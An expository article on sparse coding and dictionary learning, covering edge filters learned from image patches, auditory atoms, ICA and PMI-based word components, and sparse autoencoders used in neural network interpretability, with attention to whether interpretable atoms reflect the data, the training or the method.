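# Sparse coding of raw data: interpretable dictionaries and what they imply about neural network features

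## Dictionaries, sparse codes and the question of where features come from

Sparse coding describes each example in a dataset, such as a patch of a photograph or a vector that stands for a word, as approximately a weighted sum of a few reusable elements, which an algorithm learns from the data. The full set of elements is called the dictionary, each element is an atom, and an atom's weight in a given example is its coefficient. Neuroscientists worked on sparse coding in the 1990s as a model of how the visual cortex represents images. More recently, researchers have used a close relative, the sparse autoencoder, to break the numbers a neural network computes internally into parts that a person can name. Many of these parts look meaningful, but it is much less clear whether they reflect the network itself or mostly the text and images it processed.

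### The objective, and an example by hand

Write a data point as a vector $x$ of $D$ numbers, the dictionary as a matrix $A$ whose $m$ columns $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the atoms, and the coefficients as a vector $z$. The description is then

$$x \approx z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m = Az.$$

The code is sparse if only a few coefficients are non-zero (or clearly non-zero) for any one data point, even though every atom gets used somewhere in the dataset. The dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the data have dimensions, $m > D$. An overcomplete dictionary poses a problem straight away: there are more unknowns than equations, so if its atoms span the space, infinitely many lists of coefficients reproduce the same $x$ exactly. Something has to choose among them. In the standard objective, which Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation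 Learning*, set out in textbook form, a penalty on the coefficients does the choosing:

$$\min_{A,\,z_1,\dots,z_N} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \|x_i - A z_i\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z_i\|_1 \Big) \quad \text{with every atom of length at most } 1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept in exchange for a sparser code. Counting the non-zero coefficients would measure sparsity more literally, but minimising that count is intractable in the worst case, so the absolute sum is the usual substitute. Without the limit on the atoms' length, an optimiser could double every atom and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, and it could repeat this indefinitely.

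A dictionary with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can describe the data point (3, 4) exactly in more than one way. Using 3 of the first atom and 4 of the second gives coefficients whose absolute values sum to 7. Using 5 of the third atom alone gives a sum of 5. If the third atom has coefficient $t$, for $t$ from 0 to 5, and the first two make up the remainder, the sum is $7 - 0.4t$. Among exact descriptions, the penalty on this sum therefore favors the single atom. With $\lambda = 1$, minimizing the full objective lowers that atom's coefficient from 5 to 4.5, because this adds 0.25 of squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.5.

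If the point moves to (3, 1), the exact description with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients uses 2.25 of the first atom and 1.25 of the third, for a total of 3.5. The second atom drops out even though the point has a vertical part. Which atoms are used depends on the point, so the coefficients are not a fixed linear function of the data. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) observed that when atoms overlap in their model of the visual cortex, sparsifying uses only those needed to describe a given input.

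Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, define a dictionary so that no point has two different sufficiently sparse descriptions. If codes may have at most $k$ non-zero coefficients, they require $\|Av\| \ge \gamma \|v\|$, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, whenever $v$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. Two different $k$-sparse codes for the same point would differ by a non-zero vector with at most $2k$ non-zero entries, and $A$ would have to send that vector to zero, which the condition rules out. The three-atom dictionary satisfies the condition for $k = 1$, since no two of its atoms are parallel, and (3, 4) has exactly one single-atom description. It fails for $k = 2$, which allows the rival description "3 and 4".

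Neither the atoms nor the coefficients are known beforehand, but finding either one is a convex problem when the other is held fixed, so a common algorithm alternates between the two. The coefficient step first moves the coefficients $z$ in the direction that reduces the error, then moves each one towards zero by a set amount, making it exactly zero if it was closer than that. Buchanan and colleagues point out that this step, a matrix multiplication followed by a simple non-linear function, looks very much like a layer of a neural network. The joint problem is not convex, and the convergence results they cite for alternating schemes are local.

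### Principal and independent components

Like sparse coding, the older method of principal component analysis (PCA) describes data as weighted sums of directions. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. These directions depend only on the pairwise correlations between the measurements, which are enough to find a good low-dimensional summary but often not enough to find the causes behind the data. Suppose independent causes, each with variance 1, act along perpendicular atoms, and each is usually absent. Every direction in the space then has the same variance, so PCA cannot distinguish the true atoms from any rotated set. Rotating the atoms also leaves the squared error unchanged, but the coefficients are no longer sparse.

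Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose coefficients are as statistically independent as possible. This requires higher-order statistics, which capture regularities that averages and pairwise correlations miss. One such statistic is kurtosis, $\mathbb{E}[z^4] - 3(\mathbb{E}[z^2])^2$ for a variable with mean zero, which measures how much longer a distribution's tails are than a Gaussian's. For a Gaussian it is 0. For a coefficient that is zero nine times in ten and Gaussian otherwise, scaled to variance 1, it is 27. Along a line halfway between two such causes it falls to 13.5, so a search for the highest kurtosis leads back to the atoms. If the causes were Gaussian, the kurtosis would be 0 in every direction and could not be used to identify the atoms.

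Basic ICA finds at most as many directions as the data have dimensions, whereas sparse coding can find many more. Buchanan and colleagues fitted both an orthogonal and an overcomplete dictionary to images of handwritten digits. The overcomplete dictionary gave far sparser codes, and its atoms looked like pieces of pen strokes.

### Words as vectors

Pixels are numbers already. Words are not, and before anyone can apply sparse coding to them they need vectors. A word embedding is such a vector, computed from the words that occur near the word in question. The raw material is a table of co-occurrence statistics: how often each pair of words appears close together in a corpus, for instance within two words of each other. Raw counts mostly reflect which words are common, so it is usual to compare them with what chance would give. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) does this for a word $w$ and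 a neighbouring word $c$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} = \log \frac{\#(w,c)\cdot |D|}{\#(w)\cdot \#(c)},$$

where $\#$ stands for a count and $|D|$ is the total number of pairs. If a corpus has a million pairs, "Canada" figures in 1,000 of them and "snow" in 2,000, chance predicts 2 joint appearances. If there are 40, the PMI is $\log 20$, or about 3.

Some embeddings, of which word2vec is the best known, come from a small neural model instead of a table of co-occurrence counts. Word2vec's training objective pushes the vectors of real neighbours together and those of randomly drawn pairs apart. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that this is nearly equivalent to factorizing a matrix built from the counts. Given enough dimensions, the optimum of the word2vec variant they analysed has the dot product of a word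 vector and a context vector equal to $\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$, where $k$ is the number of random pairs per real one. With fewer dimensions the match is approximate, and closest for frequent pairs. Such an embedding is a compressed table of counts, so if sparse coding finds an atom in it that groups words by topic, the topic was already present in the counts.

### Activations, superposition and sparse autoencoders

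A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and the numbers it computes on the way are its activations. A single neuron, which corresponds to one entry in a layer's list of activations, often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This is possible because a space with hundreds of dimensions holds far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. The overlap causes little interference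 as long as few features are present at once.

If that is right, recovering the features is a sparse coding problem with activations in the place of pixels. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer which learns to reproduce its own input. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes coefficients $f(x)$ from an activation vector $x$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

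$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the vectors $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. The training loss is the familiar one,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1 .$$

Each hidden unit is a latent, and the corresponding column of $W_d$ is its atom. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest coefficients for each input. Either way, a single pass through the encoder replaces the step-by-step search for coefficients, which makes the method fast enough for very large datasets. The Anthropic team trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. They also avoided the classical algorithms because a powerful search might recover structure from the activations that the network itself cannot access. An encoder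 about as simple as the network's own layers seemed less likely to do so.

### What "interpretable" means in practice

People call an atom interpretable when someone can state what it responds to. To work this out, researchers collect the inputs on which the atom's coefficient is largest and write down what those inputs have in common, such as Arabic script, strings of DNA letters, or complaints about inaction in Congress. A dictionary with tens of thousands of atoms is too large to label by hand, so a language model writes the explanations and researchers then check them. The auto-interpretability score measures how well an explanation predicts where the atom is active.

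*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways to compute the score. In the original form, "simulation", a language model reads the explanation and predicts the latent's value on each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. This takes a lot of compute. The "detection" test takes less, because the model only has to say which passages contain words that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", the model sees passages with certain words marked and judges whether those are the words that activate the latent.

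All of these scores depend on whether a latent activates in a describable set of circumstances, not on what the network does afterwards. Bricken and colleagues say that if a decomposition is meant to explain a network, its atoms should also have downstream effects that fit their descriptions, and together they should account for a good part of what the layer does.

### Three sources of an interpretable atom

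Activations are transformed data, so an interpretable atom found in them may come from the data, the network's training or the decomposition method.

Text about Canada has regularities whether or not any network reads it, and a layer that only passes its input along will pass those along too. A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave an example in which the inputs lie on a complicated curve in the plane and the network only rotates the plane. A sparse dictionary for the rotated points will cut the curve into distinct pieces, none of which plays any part in the rotation. The post distinguishes "features of the activations" from "features of the model", which are structure that the network's own computations use. Features of the data are structure already present in the inputs.

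Most interpretability researchers hope to study features that come from training. A network that has learned to predict text may compute quantities that no simple summary of the input contains, and a dictionary atom may correspond to one of them.

Features can also come from the method itself. In the three-atom example, the penalty favors describing (3, 4) as 5 of one atom. If two separate causes of strength 3 and 4 had produced the point, that description would still have the lower penalty, but it would be wrong. In replies to comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, its writers argued that a network need not use the sparsest available description of its own activations, so training an SAE on one layer cannot show whether the network works with "red" and "square" or with "red square". The problem is worse when two features always appear together in the data, because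 then, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg note, no dictionary can separate them.

To separate the three sources, researchers need comparisons that vary one at a time. The crudest comparison leaves out the network. If sparse coding of raw pixels yields edge filters, and sparse coding of word embeddings yields topical groups of words, then the data and the method are enough to produce atoms of that kind. A trained network might still use the same structure, so this comparison alone cannot settle where its features come from. Rerunning a decomposition with a different random start, dictionary size or penalty shows what comes from the method.

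Another option is to alter the data. A Gaussian surrogate is artificial data with the same mean and pairwise correlations as the original but no other structure. Atoms that vanish when it replaces the real data must have depended on higher-order statistics. If a formula that uses only co-occurrence statistics predicts how a language model arranges its internal vectors, the arrangement needs no more elaborate explanation. Heap and colleagues run SAEs on networks with random weights, which removes the effect of training but keeps the architecture and the data. They add a control that feeds in fresh noise for every word, which also removes the structure of the text.

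Evidence that a network uses an atom has to come from intervention, by deleting or amplifying the atom's contribution to the activations and observing how the output changes. SAE training doesn't use these downstream effects, so Bricken and colleagues could treat them as an independent check on their atoms. However, intervening on a direction that is only close to one the network really uses will also change the output, a limit raised in the same discussion of the Apollo post.

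## Learning from image pixels: edge filters

The best-known dictionary learned directly from pixels comes from the 1996 paper *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. Olshausen and Field trained it on small patches of landscape photographs, with no labels and only the task of rebuilding each patch from a few atoms. Most of the atoms came to look like short edges or bars, each with its own position, angle and size. They resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, which are neurons in the primary visual cortex of mammals. A simple cell's receptive field is the small region of the scene that affects the cell, together with the pattern of light and dark there that excites it.

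### Why expect a sparse code

Physiologists had known since the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in the 1960s that many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place and angle, but it was less clear why. *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) traces one answer to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed that the visual system removes redundancy by recoding its input into signals that are as independent as possible. For Barlow, an edge was a "suspicious coincidence" because many pixels change together along a line. One signal for the whole edge can replace many signals that largely repeat each other.

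Information theory connects this idea to sparsity. Entropy, written $H$, measures how unpredictable a quantity is, and mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For two coefficients,

$$I(z_1, z_2) = H(z_1) + H(z_2) - H(z_1, z_2).$$

If the code preserves the information in the image, the last term stays fixed, so lowering the entropy of the individual coefficients also lowers their dependence on each other. A coefficient that is almost always near zero and occasionally large has low entropy for its variance, while a Gaussian coefficient has the highest possible.

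David Field had argued that natural images suit such a code because a few descriptors from a large set are enough to describe any one image. Olshausen and Field presented this as a conjecture and tested it by making the coefficients as sparse as they could and seeing which atoms resulted.

### Settling the coefficients, then adjusting the atoms

For a patch $x$, a dictionary $A$ and coefficients $z$, the cost is

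$$E = \|x - Az\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(z_i/\sigma),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the coefficients. With $S(u) = |u|$ this is the standard sparse coding objective. Olshausen and Field also tried $\log(1+u^2)$ and $-e^{-u^2}$, and all three gave qualitatively similar results. As functions of $u^2$, all three rise more and more slowly, so one large coefficient costs less than several moderate ones with the same sum of squares. With the logarithmic penalty, for example, two scaled coefficients of 1 and 1 cost $2\log 2$, about 1.39, whereas $\sqrt{2}$ and 0 cost $\log 3$, about 1.10.

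The penalty is also an assumption about images. Olshausen and Field's companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), interprets the penalty as the negative logarithm of each coefficient value's prior probability. Under this interpretation, the logarithmic penalty corresponds to a Cauchy distribution and the absolute value to an exponential one, both of which have longer tails than a Gaussian.

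Learning alternates between two steps. In the first, the atoms stay fixed and the coefficients for one patch change until they settle. Leaving out constant factors, each coefficient moves according to

$$\dot z_i = a_i^{\top}(x - \hat x) - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\, S'(z_i/\sigma), \qquad \hat x = Az.$$

The first term measures how well atom $a_i$ matches the part of the patch that the current description misses. If another atom already accounts for an edge, that edge does little to increase the coefficient of a similar atom. The second term pulls the coefficient towards zero. With the logarithmic penalty, this pull is strongest at $u = 1$ and falls to less than 40% of its maximum at $u = 5$, so small coefficients shrink while large ones change little.

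The second step changes the atoms slightly, using an average over many patches:

$$\Delta a_i = \eta \, \big\langle z_i \,(x - \hat x) \big\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is a small learning rate. Each atom moves towards whatever remained unexplained in the patches where it was active. If an atom is often active on patches where the description misses the same thin dark line, it gradually acquires that line. Olshausen and Field adjusted each atom's length to keep the variance of all the coefficients equal, instead of setting a fixed limit on length. Neither step refers to edges, angles or position.

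### Ten landscapes and 192 atoms

Olshausen and Field trained on ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. They whitened the photographs, filtering them so that coarse and fine patterns had roughly equal strength, and then cut out patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

Whitening is necessary because of how the squared error weighs different patterns. In natural scenes, the amplitude of a pattern falls roughly in inverse proportion to its spatial frequency, which is the number of times it repeats across the picture. A pattern that repeats 10 times has about ten times the amplitude of one that repeats 100 times, and therefore about a hundred times the influence on the squared error. On raw pixels, minimizing the error would mostly mean reproducing gradual changes in brightness, and sharp edges would hardly count. The filter multiplied the amplitude at frequency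 $f$ by

$$R(f) = f\, e^{-(f/f_0)^4}, \qquad f_0 = 200 \text{ cycles per picture}.$$

The factor $f$ evens out the spectrum. The exponential removes the very highest frequencies, where the square pixel grid produces artefacts.

The dictionary had 192 atoms, which began as random patterns. That is fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch, but the filter had already removed much of the finest detail. For each patch, the algorithm adjusted the coefficients until the objective function was changing by less than 1%, and it updated the atoms once every 100 patches. The dictionary became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

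Most of the resulting atoms were localized, meaning their light and dark areas occupied only a small part of the patch, though the low-frequency atoms spread more widely. The atoms were also oriented, with long light and dark bands at a particular angle, and bandpass, responding to detail within a limited range of sizes. Together they covered the different positions, angles and scales. Earlier learning algorithms had failed to produce a full set of atoms that were localized, oriented and bandpass.

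The atoms had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, with a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with about 1.5 octaves for simple cells. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the highest frequency in a typical atom's range was a little over twice the lowest. The atoms were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

An atom is a pattern that the code adds to rebuild a patch, while a receptive field describes what makes a unit respond. The two can differ when atoms compete. Olshausen and Field mapped the receptive fields by presenting a single spot at each position and recording every coefficient. The fields closely resembled the atoms but were somewhat smaller, because the competition and the penalty make each unit more selective.

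Training also made the codes sparser. The entropy of the coefficients fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits and their kurtosis rose from 7.0 to 20, while the squared reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. The initial values come from random atoms under the same penalty, so even an untrained dictionary gives coefficients with long tails once the penalty is applied. Sparse coefficients are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found structure in the data. The rise in kurtosis is better evidence, because only the atoms changed.

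### What the atoms owe to the images

Olshausen and Field did not find the result surprising, because "it simply reflects the fact that natural images contain localized, oriented structures". On this reading, the atoms are features of the data. The edges could only have come from the training images, and when the same algorithm ran on artificial images made of other sparse elements, it recovered those elements instead.

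The atoms depend on both the images and the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, mixtures of the edges that span the same space would rebuild the patches equally well. The form of the model also limits what it can find. Photographs contain surfaces, objects and shadows as well as edges, but a weighted sum of fixed patterns on a 16-by-16 patch has no good way to represent a leaf as the same leaf when it is turned and in shade. Bell and Sejnowski describe edges as the first level of invariance in images, detectable by linear filters alone, and expect invariance to shifts, rotation or lighting to need non-linear methods.

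Networks trained to classify photographs also develop edge filters in their first layer. Sparse coding learns edge filters without a classification task, so we can infer little from these filters alone about what learning to classify adds.

### Why principal components miss the edges

Olshausen and Field also computed the principal components of 8-by-8 patches from natural scenes. All 64 components spread across the whole patch, and most did not resemble any known cortical receptive field. The first few seemed oriented, but only because they consisted of a small number of low-frequency waves.

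This follows from what PCA uses. In a large collection of photographs, the covariance between two pixels depends almost entirely on how far apart they are and in what direction, and hardly at all on where in the picture they lie. Write it as $c(p-q)$ for pixels at $p$ and $q$. Multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave of frequency $k$ gives

$$\sum_q c(p-q)\, e^{ik\cdot q} = \hat c(k)\, e^{ik\cdot p},$$

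which is the same wave multiplied by a number. That makes the wave a principal component, and the number $\hat c(k)$ is its variance. On a finite patch the equation holds only approximately, because the sum stops at the borders. Since a wave extends across the whole patch, so do the components.

An edge is a combination of many such waves, with their phases aligned so that they all change from dark to light at the same place. Pairwise correlations determine the strength of each wave but not its phase. Photographs with scrambled phases therefore have the same correlations as the originals, and Olshausen and Field found that their principal components look identical too. Pairwise correlations are also insufficient for orientation, because knowing how often two pixels are dark together does not determine whether a third pixel on the same line will be dark. Olshausen and Field point out that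 describing lines and edges requires statistics of at least three points.

### More atoms than dimensions

Simple cells behave almost like linear filters, whose response to two patterns together is the sum of their responses to each, but they depart from this slightly. A sparse code with overlapping atoms does too, because it uses only the atoms that a given patch needs. In their 1997 paper on overcomplete dictionaries, Olshausen and Field suggested that this selection might explain the cells' weak non-linearity, and they derived predictions about how units should interact when an animal views natural scenes.

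Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, cite an estimate that roughly 100,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex analyze signals from a 14-by-14 array of input fibers. That is about 500 neurons per input, a far higher ratio than their simulations could handle.

Another argument for extra atoms, made by Lewicki and Sejnowski in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, is that an overcomplete dictionary can approximate the distribution of the data more closely. Suppose points in a plane lie along three lines that cross at the origin. A dictionary of two atoms can reproduce every point, but its atoms can align with only two of the lines, so points on the third need two coefficients instead of one.

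### Independent components of natural scenes

Bell and Sejnowski also learned edge filters, but they used ICA and did not require sparsity. ICA aims for independent coefficients, a goal close to Barlow's original proposal. The training data were 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes.

ICA learns a matrix of filters $W$ and computes the coefficients of a patch $x$ as $u = Wx$. Each coefficient is the dot product of a filter and the patch, and the atoms are the columns of $W^{-1}$. Bell and Sejnowski first whitened the patches exactly, removing all pairwise correlations. Many filter matrices produce uncorrelated coefficients, and rotating one such set of filters gives another. PCA produces wave-shaped filters that cover the patch, while the symmetrical matrix has filters with a central spot one pixel wide and a surround of the opposite sign.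 Because whitening removes the pairwise correlations, ICA must use higher-order statistics to select among these matrices.

Their algorithm passes each coefficient through an S-shaped function, $y_i = 1/(1+e^{-u_i})$, and maximizes the joint entropy of the results. Learning stops changing the filters, on average, when

$$\big\langle (2y_i - 1)\, u_j \big\rangle = \begin{cases} 1 & i = j \\ 0 & i \ne j. \end{cases}$$

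Ordinary decorrelation requires only that $u_i$ and $u_j$ be uncorrelated. The condition here instead uses a nonlinear function of $u_i$, which brings in its cube and higher powers, so it responds to the phase alignments that PCA misses.

Most of the 144 filters were localized and oriented. Starting from random filters, or from data without the initial whitening, gave qualitatively similar results. On the original photographs, the ICA filters' coefficients had an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for PCA and 4.5 for the single-pixel filters. The atoms also looked like edges, but they extended across the patch and did not cover the broad range of scales that Olshausen and Field had found. When Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on Olshausen's filtered images, they obtained localized atoms at several scales, so part of the difference between the two dictionaries came from the preprocessing.

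The two methods are less independent than they seem. Bell and Sejnowski acknowledge that using their S-shaped function amounts to assuming that the components have longer tails than a Gaussian, so their choice of function introduces a preference for sparsity.

*Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells* (van Hateren and van der Schaaf, 1998), a larger study, mostly avoids this objection. It used an ICA algorithm that searches for extreme values of kurtosis in either direction, so it could have found components with shorter tails than a Gaussian. On natural images, it found only long-tailed ones. This is good evidence that the sparsity is a property of the images and not just a result of the penalty.

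### Testing the filters against macaque cells

Van Hateren and van der Schaaf photographed 4,212 scenes in woods, open country and towns. A typical run used 120,000 patches of 18 by 18 pixels from 100 to 120 consecutive pictures, and they repeated the analysis on different parts of the collection. They then used a chi-squared test to compare the distributions of several filter properties with published measurements of simple cells in macaque monkeys. In this test, a low p-value means a difference as large as the observed one would be unlikely if the two distributions were the same.

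| Property | Test of filters against cells |
|---|---|
| Range of spatial frequencies (bandwidth) | p > 0.26 |
| Range of orientations | p > 0.18 |
| Length of receptive field | p > 0.68 |
| Ratio of length to width | p > 0.47 |
| Preferred spatial frequency | p far below 0.001 |

The first four tests found no significant difference, but they were fairly lenient. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf based the filters' error bars on the spread between different sets of photographs, which is larger than the uncertainty of the average. They also stretched the filters' length scale to fit the cells, so the length test compares only the shape of the distributions.

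Pictures of a waterside with grass and reeds led to noticeably different filters from pictures taken inside a wood, even though the two sets did not look very different at first sight. Dictionaries of this kind follow the statistics of the images they are learned from, so one set of 18-by-18 components does not suit every landscape.

Some of the filters' properties came from the pixel grid. Too many filters were exactly horizontal or vertical. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf rotated every patch to a random angle, which reduced this excess somewhat but did not remove it. The rotated patches could have had no preferred direction, so the excess had to be an artefact. In early runs, about 30% of the filters had no orientation and covered only a few pixels, and the researchers excluded these as artefacts too. In later runs, they first discarded the roughly one quarter of dimensions with the least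 variance, and all the filters were then oriented.

### Where the match with the cortex fails

The failed test in the table concerns scale. Simple cells vary widely in the size of the detail they prefer, whereas ICA filters cluster near the finest detail the pixels allow. Olshausen and Field's atoms include more coarse patterns, but still considerably fewer than recordings show. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf thought including time was the most likely remedy. In a preliminary analysis of video, they found many filters for coarse detail, which were associated with faster movement in the scene.

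A second discrepancy concerns shape. In 2002, the neuroscientist Dario Ringach showed that the early models produce edge detectors that are too much alike, while cells in cats and monkeys have more varied receptive fields. Rehn and Sommer suspected the form of the penalty. The smooth penalty that Olshausen and Field used holds down activity overall, but many coefficients can remain small without being zero. Rehn and Sommer instead charged a fixed price $\theta$ for every active unit:

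$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Az\|_2^2 + \theta \cdot (\text{number of non-zero coefficients}).$$

A unit is then worth using only if it lowers the halved squared error by more than $\theta$, and the penalty for an active unit doesn't depend on the size of its coefficient. Because minimizing this count exactly is intractable, they derived an approximation that a network of competing neurons can compute. With three times as many atoms as input dimensions, the model accurately predicted the distribution of receptive field shapes in both cats and monkeys.

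Changing the penalty may not be the only way to get this variety. Models that keep the absolute-value penalty but have four times as many atoms as pixels show a similar range of shapes, although as of 2011 nobody had compared them quantitatively with recordings. That year, neuroscientists also addressed doubts about whether real neurons could carry out sparse coding at all by building a network of spiking neurons in which each connection changes using only signals available at that connection. This network too learned varied receptive fields from natural images.

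Even a perfect match in shape would not show what the cells are for. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, questioned how much orientation selectivity helps in coding natural images. Edges can be a regularity of photographs that a sparse dictionary finds, but the cortex may detect them for a reason other than efficient coding. Olshausen and Field also did not explain other properties of simple cells, such as their preference for one direction of movement, or the strongly non-linear responses of neurons further along the visual pathway.

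### The same approach with sound

Work on natural sound tests whether these results are specific to photographs. In 2002, Michael Lewicki applied ICA to short stretches of natural sound, and the filters that best encoded speech closely matched the frequency tuning of auditory nerve fibers in cats. Stilp and Assgari noted that the speech in that study was all American English, and they extended the analysis to other languages in *Languages across the world are efficiently coded by the auditory system* (2015).

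ICA cuts a recording into blocks of fixed length, and a click or vowel may fall across the boundary between two blocks. Smith and Lewicki, in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters* (2004), replaced the blocks with atoms that can start at any moment:

$$x(t) = \sum_{m}\sum_{i} s_i^m\, \phi_m(t - \tau_i^m) + \varepsilon(t).$$

Here $\phi_m$ is an atom, a short waveform, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Each occurrence of an atom has its own strength $s_i^m$ and starting time $\tau_i^m$. To encode a recording, the algorithm finds the atom and starting time that best match it, subtracts that contribution, and repeats this on what is left until the best match falls below a threshold. The algorithm then adjusts the atoms towards the remaining error, much as in the image algorithm.

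Smith and Lewicki started with 30 atoms of random noise and trained them on recorded sentences. The atoms became tones that begin abruptly and fade gradually. They compared these with measurements from the auditory nerve of cats. *Efficient auditory coding* (Zhang, 2018) explains that physiologists obtain such measurements by playing white noise to an animal and averaging the noise just before each nerve impulse. The average estimates the waveform the fiber responds to. Of the 30 atoms, 25 had a correlation above 0.8 with a measured waveform, and the other five were above 0.5.

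These figures somewhat overstate the similarity, because Smith and Lewicki chose the closest waveform for each atom from a large collection and aligned the two by hand. A comparison across the whole set is less open to this objection, and it showed that the atoms' bandwidth increased with their frequency in much the same way as in the nerve fibers.

The code was also efficient at low bit rates, reproducing speech at 10 to 20 kilobits per second with about twice the fidelity of standard codes built from Fourier waves or wavelets. Above 60 kilobits per second, the standard codes did much better, possibly because the learned atoms suit the louder parts of speech and not its faintest details.

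The atoms that Smith and Lewicki trained on music lasted longer than those they trained on speech. *Neurobiology*, DeWeese's commentary on their later, 2006 work, explains the difference by comparing atoms to a vocabulary of only four words for musical instruments. "Guitar", "bass", "drums" and "keyboard" might suit a rock band, but "woodwind", "brass", "percussion" and "string" would be more useful for an orchestra. In the 2006 work, the atoms that best fitted the cat's auditory nerve were trained on a particular mixture of animal calls and two kinds of environmental sound, but atoms trained on speech alone fitted equally well. Cats did not evolve to hear speech, so some researchers have suggested that speech instead makes efficient use of the hearing that mammals already had.

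## Learning from word statistics: topical atoms

For text, the equivalent of a photograph's pixels is a table of counts that records how often words occur near each other or which documents they occur in. Dictionaries learned from these tables tend to group words by subject or grammatical role, even though the learning procedure doesn't specify either.

### Readable directions in a table of counts

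Latent semantic analysis, which dates from 1990, starts from a table of how many times each word occurs in each document. Singular value decomposition (SVD), the matrix calculation behind PCA, then approximates the table as closely as possible using a smaller number of perpendicular directions. The compressed table helps find related documents, but the individual directions are hard to interpret, as were the directions PCA found in image patches.

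In *WordICA*, Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010) kept the SVD step and then used ICA to rotate the axes. ICA needs non-Gaussian data, and word counts are clearly non-Gaussian because most words never occur next to most other words, while a few pairs are very common. Their first experiment used 4.9 million words of email from the Connectionists mailing list. For each of 100 common words, they counted how often each of 2,000 frequent words came immediately after it. They took logarithms of the counts so that the most common words would not dominate, then extracted ten components.

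Most of the components matched a class that a linguist would recognize. One was strongest for "will", "can", "may", "should", "would" and "must", and another was shared by "his", "our" and "their". "Psychology", "neuroscience" and "science" scored highly on the component for singular nouns and on another for scientific fields, so the method represented each word as a sum of two properties. It worked less well for "include" and "is", which were spread over several components, perhaps because there were only ten components for a hundred words.

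In a larger experiment, Honkela and colleagues analyzed 10,000 words from a 22-million-word corpus of Project Gutenberg books and compared the components with 58 grammatical categories from a hand-tagged corpus. Pairs of ICA components separated the categories better than pairs of SVD dimensions, however many components they extracted. But the full set of ICA components is a rotation of the full set of SVD dimensions, so it holds the same information and only makes it easier to read.

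These classes are mostly grammatical because the context was short. The word after "must" is usually a verb, whatever the text is about. Using a whole document as the context discards word order and nearly all the grammar, so the components reflect topics instead. The choice of context therefore strongly affects what kind of atom results. Other researchers have since run ICA on pretrained embeddings, where "ferrari" is roughly the sum of a component for cars and one for Italian things, although only some of the components are interpretable.

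ICA allows negative coefficients, which are awkward to interpret. In 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues avoided them by factorizing a table of PMI values into 300 dimensions, with sparse, nonnegative coefficients for each word. Researchers commonly set negative PMI values to zero for a similar reason. As Levy and Goldberg point out, people can easily think of "snow" as something that goes with "Canada", but find it much harder to think of "desert" as something that doesn't.

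### How much of an embedding is data

Most later work starts from embeddings such as word2vec, which come out of an optimizer. Levy and Goldberg's result that such an embedding is nearly a compressed table of counts has a short derivation. Let $x$ be the dot product of the vectors for a word $w$ and a neighbouring word $c$. This pair's contribution to the quantity that word2vec training maximizes is

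$$\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x) \;+\; k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The first term comes from the real occurrences of the pair, and the second from the number of times it should turn up among the random pairs, of which there are $k$ per real one. If the vectors have enough dimensions for each dot product to vary independently, setting the derivative to zero gives

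$$e^{x} = \frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)},$$

and the logarithm of the right-hand side is $\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$. If "Canada" and "snow" occur together 40 times when chance predicts 2, and $k=5$, the best dot product is $\log(40/10)$, or about 1.4. The only inputs are counts.

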